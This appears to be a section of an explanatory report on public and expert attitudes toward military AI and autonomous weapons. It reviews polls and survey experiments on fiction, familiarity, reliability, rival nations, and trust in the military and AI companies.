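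Films might have made people afraid of military AI before pollsters asked about it. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment published in 2018, and described it in Good Authority, a political science website. People who had seen more fiction about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among heavy viewers, the link was stronger if the researchers reminded them of popular culture first. Fiction may therefore supply some of the images people have in mind. It is a weaker explanation for a gap between the public and experts, because AI researchers have presumably seen the same films, and they were more opposed than the public.

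### Experience with everyday AI

Few people have seen a military AI system, but most have used a chatbot. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people judge military AI by the AI they already use, which would explain why belief in AI's general benefits predicted support for military uses so well. If so, a useful homework assistant could make a targeting system seem more acceptable.

Americans who use AI a lot have a better opinion of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and asked what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, but people who dislike it may also avoid it.

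Weapons seem to be an exception to this pattern. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports that Americans who knew AI and similar technologies well were more supportive of every autonomous use in the study except weapons. Opposition to military uses also rose slightly between 2018 and 2020. The finding about familiarity need not conflict with the nine-country survey, because knowing a technology well is different from believing that it benefits society. AI researchers know the technology best, and most of them opposed working on autonomous weapons.

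Younger Americans also don't fit the theory well. In Quinnipiac's March poll, members of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, were the most likely to say they knew a lot about AI. They also opposed its use for selecting military targets by 69% to 24%, a much wider margin than among adults as a whole. The oldest group supported it by 47% to 32%. In a 2018 Ipsos poll across several countries, opposition instead increased with age, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban on these weapons. The polls make it hard to blame opposition on older people's fear of new technology, but they don't prove that young people changed their minds, because they covered different countries and asked different questions.

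Knowledge can also increase both hope and fear. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 50% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, and 44% were excited about it. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 31% and 12%. Some respondents probably overrated their own knowledge. Still, their answers fit the idea that people who rate AI's risks highly often consider it important, which may be why people who perceived more risk in the nine-country survey also tended to be more supportive.

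### Would more reliable machines change people's minds?

Some people oppose autonomous weapons because they believe a machine should not decide to kill anyone, however accurate it is. Engineers tend to treat opposition as doubt about how well the weapons work, which better performance could remove. Researchers can distinguish these objections by telling people that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier and seeing whether their answers change. This information should increase support among people who fear mistakes, but it gives those who morally object to the machine's role no reason to become more supportive.

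Horowitz and Maxey (2020) suggested in *Morally Opposed?* that public attitudes might reflect uncertainty about whether the weapons would work as much as moral qualms. In the published version (2026), they argue that the stability of an attitude depends on how strong a person's moral conviction is and whether it concerns the nature of the weapon or its results. A promise of fewer civilian deaths might win over someone concerned with results, but it would do little to persuade someone who objects to the weapon's nature.

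Experiments have found more evidence of the first kind of opposition. In one with a large American sample, attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought autonomous weapons would make more errors than weapons under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more opposed. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues later ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries.

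These results suggest that a good safety record would win over many opponents, but probably not all. In ITIF's February poll, 75% of Americans said AI was not *yet* reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, so they might accept a better system later. But 79% said a human should *always* make the final decision. People may agree to "always" without thinking about exceptions, so the second answer does not prove that they hold a firm moral principle. It does mean that military leaders could not assume the public would accept weapons that kill without human approval once those weapons met some accuracy target.

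Americans want humans involved in medical uses of AI as well as in decisions to kill. In March, Quinnipiac asked them to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and 81% still wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, while only 3% would rely on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of distrust. The preference could also be sensible, since a tool that is more accurate than a doctor may still make mistakes the doctor would catch. The same reasoning applies to weapons only if the person has enough time and information to notice the mistake, and a fast battle may allow neither.

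### Rivals

Gallup found that support rose by 14 points if other nations built the weapons first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had found a similar effect in a 2016 experiment that varied what people read before giving their opinion. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and willingness to use them rose if they would protect American troops. Horowitz defended the study against Carpenter's criticism in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

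Carpenter objected that all the situations in Horowitz's experiment favoured the weapons. Support can hardly fall if people read only about dangerous rivals and the lives of American soldiers. Telling some of them that the weapon had killed a busload of children, or that rivals had agreed to a ban, might move opinion just as far in the other direction. The same criticism applies to Gallup's second question. Horowitz's result still matters because governments will argue for these weapons in much the same way. It shows that opposition can weaken under pressure, but not what people would think after hearing both sides.

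The type of enemy seems to matter less. In the four-country experiment, Rosendorf's group described the opponent as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and the choice made no significant difference. It may be enough that people feel someone dangerous will have the weapon.

Rivalry with China could also help explain why AI researchers and the public differ. Americans considered competition with China over AI much more important than the researchers did, so a warning about China may persuade the public more easily. Zhang and colleagues point out that the researchers' low score may partly reflect the question, which asked how important it was for companies and governments to *manage* the risk. A researcher could believe the danger was real but doubt that companies and governments could do much about it. The survey was also international, so some researchers may have had no reason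 to take the American side. Those who took their first degree in Europe rated the issue at 1.59, compared with 1.90 for those who took it in the United States and 2.26 for those who took it in China.

### Trust and professional interests

Whether people accept a weapon also depends on who will control it. In the earlier surveys, Americans and AI researchers rated how far they trusted various organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest, from 0 to 3. The American public gave the US military 1.56, one of the highest scores it gave any organisation, while researchers working in the United States gave the military 0.73. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06.

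Distrust of the armed forces is probably one of the better explanations for the researchers' stronger opposition. Someone who trusts the armed forces can support research on a dangerous weapon because they expect the military to use it carefully or not at all. But distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers mildly favoured logistics work for the same armed forces.

The military's advantage with the public may also have shrunk. When Morning Consult asked in February 2026 whom people trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% chose the military, and the same share chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, and a quarter of people were unsure. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Voters who sided with Anthropic against Hegseth therefore did not necessarily have much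 confidence in the industry, and some may have just wanted somebody to be able to refuse.

General unease could account for some of these answers. In the February poll, Morning Consult also asked how concerned people were about six uses of AI, and the share who were "very concerned" ranged only from 53% to 56% (*Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance*, 2026). Nearly the same share were very concerned about weapons that choose their own targets as about misinformation and online tracking. If people had weighed each danger separately, their answers would probably have varied more.

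Experts have professional reasons for their views as well. AI researchers who object to autonomous weapons may have employers who ask them to build one, and colleagues in the countries that would be targets. National security professionals may have spent their careers with commanders they trust to use weapons responsibly. Neither group is necessarily wrong. Researchers know how often these systems fail, and officers are more likely to know what happens when an army lacks a weapon that its enemy has.

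Some AI researchers have said they would act on their objections. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents might not follow through, but there was a precedent. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse images with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

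Those answers may not describe the industry now. Only 17% of the researchers who received the survey answered any of it, and they were more likely than the rest to work at universities. In July 2025, according to Axios, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, whose employees had once persuaded it to give up this kind of work.
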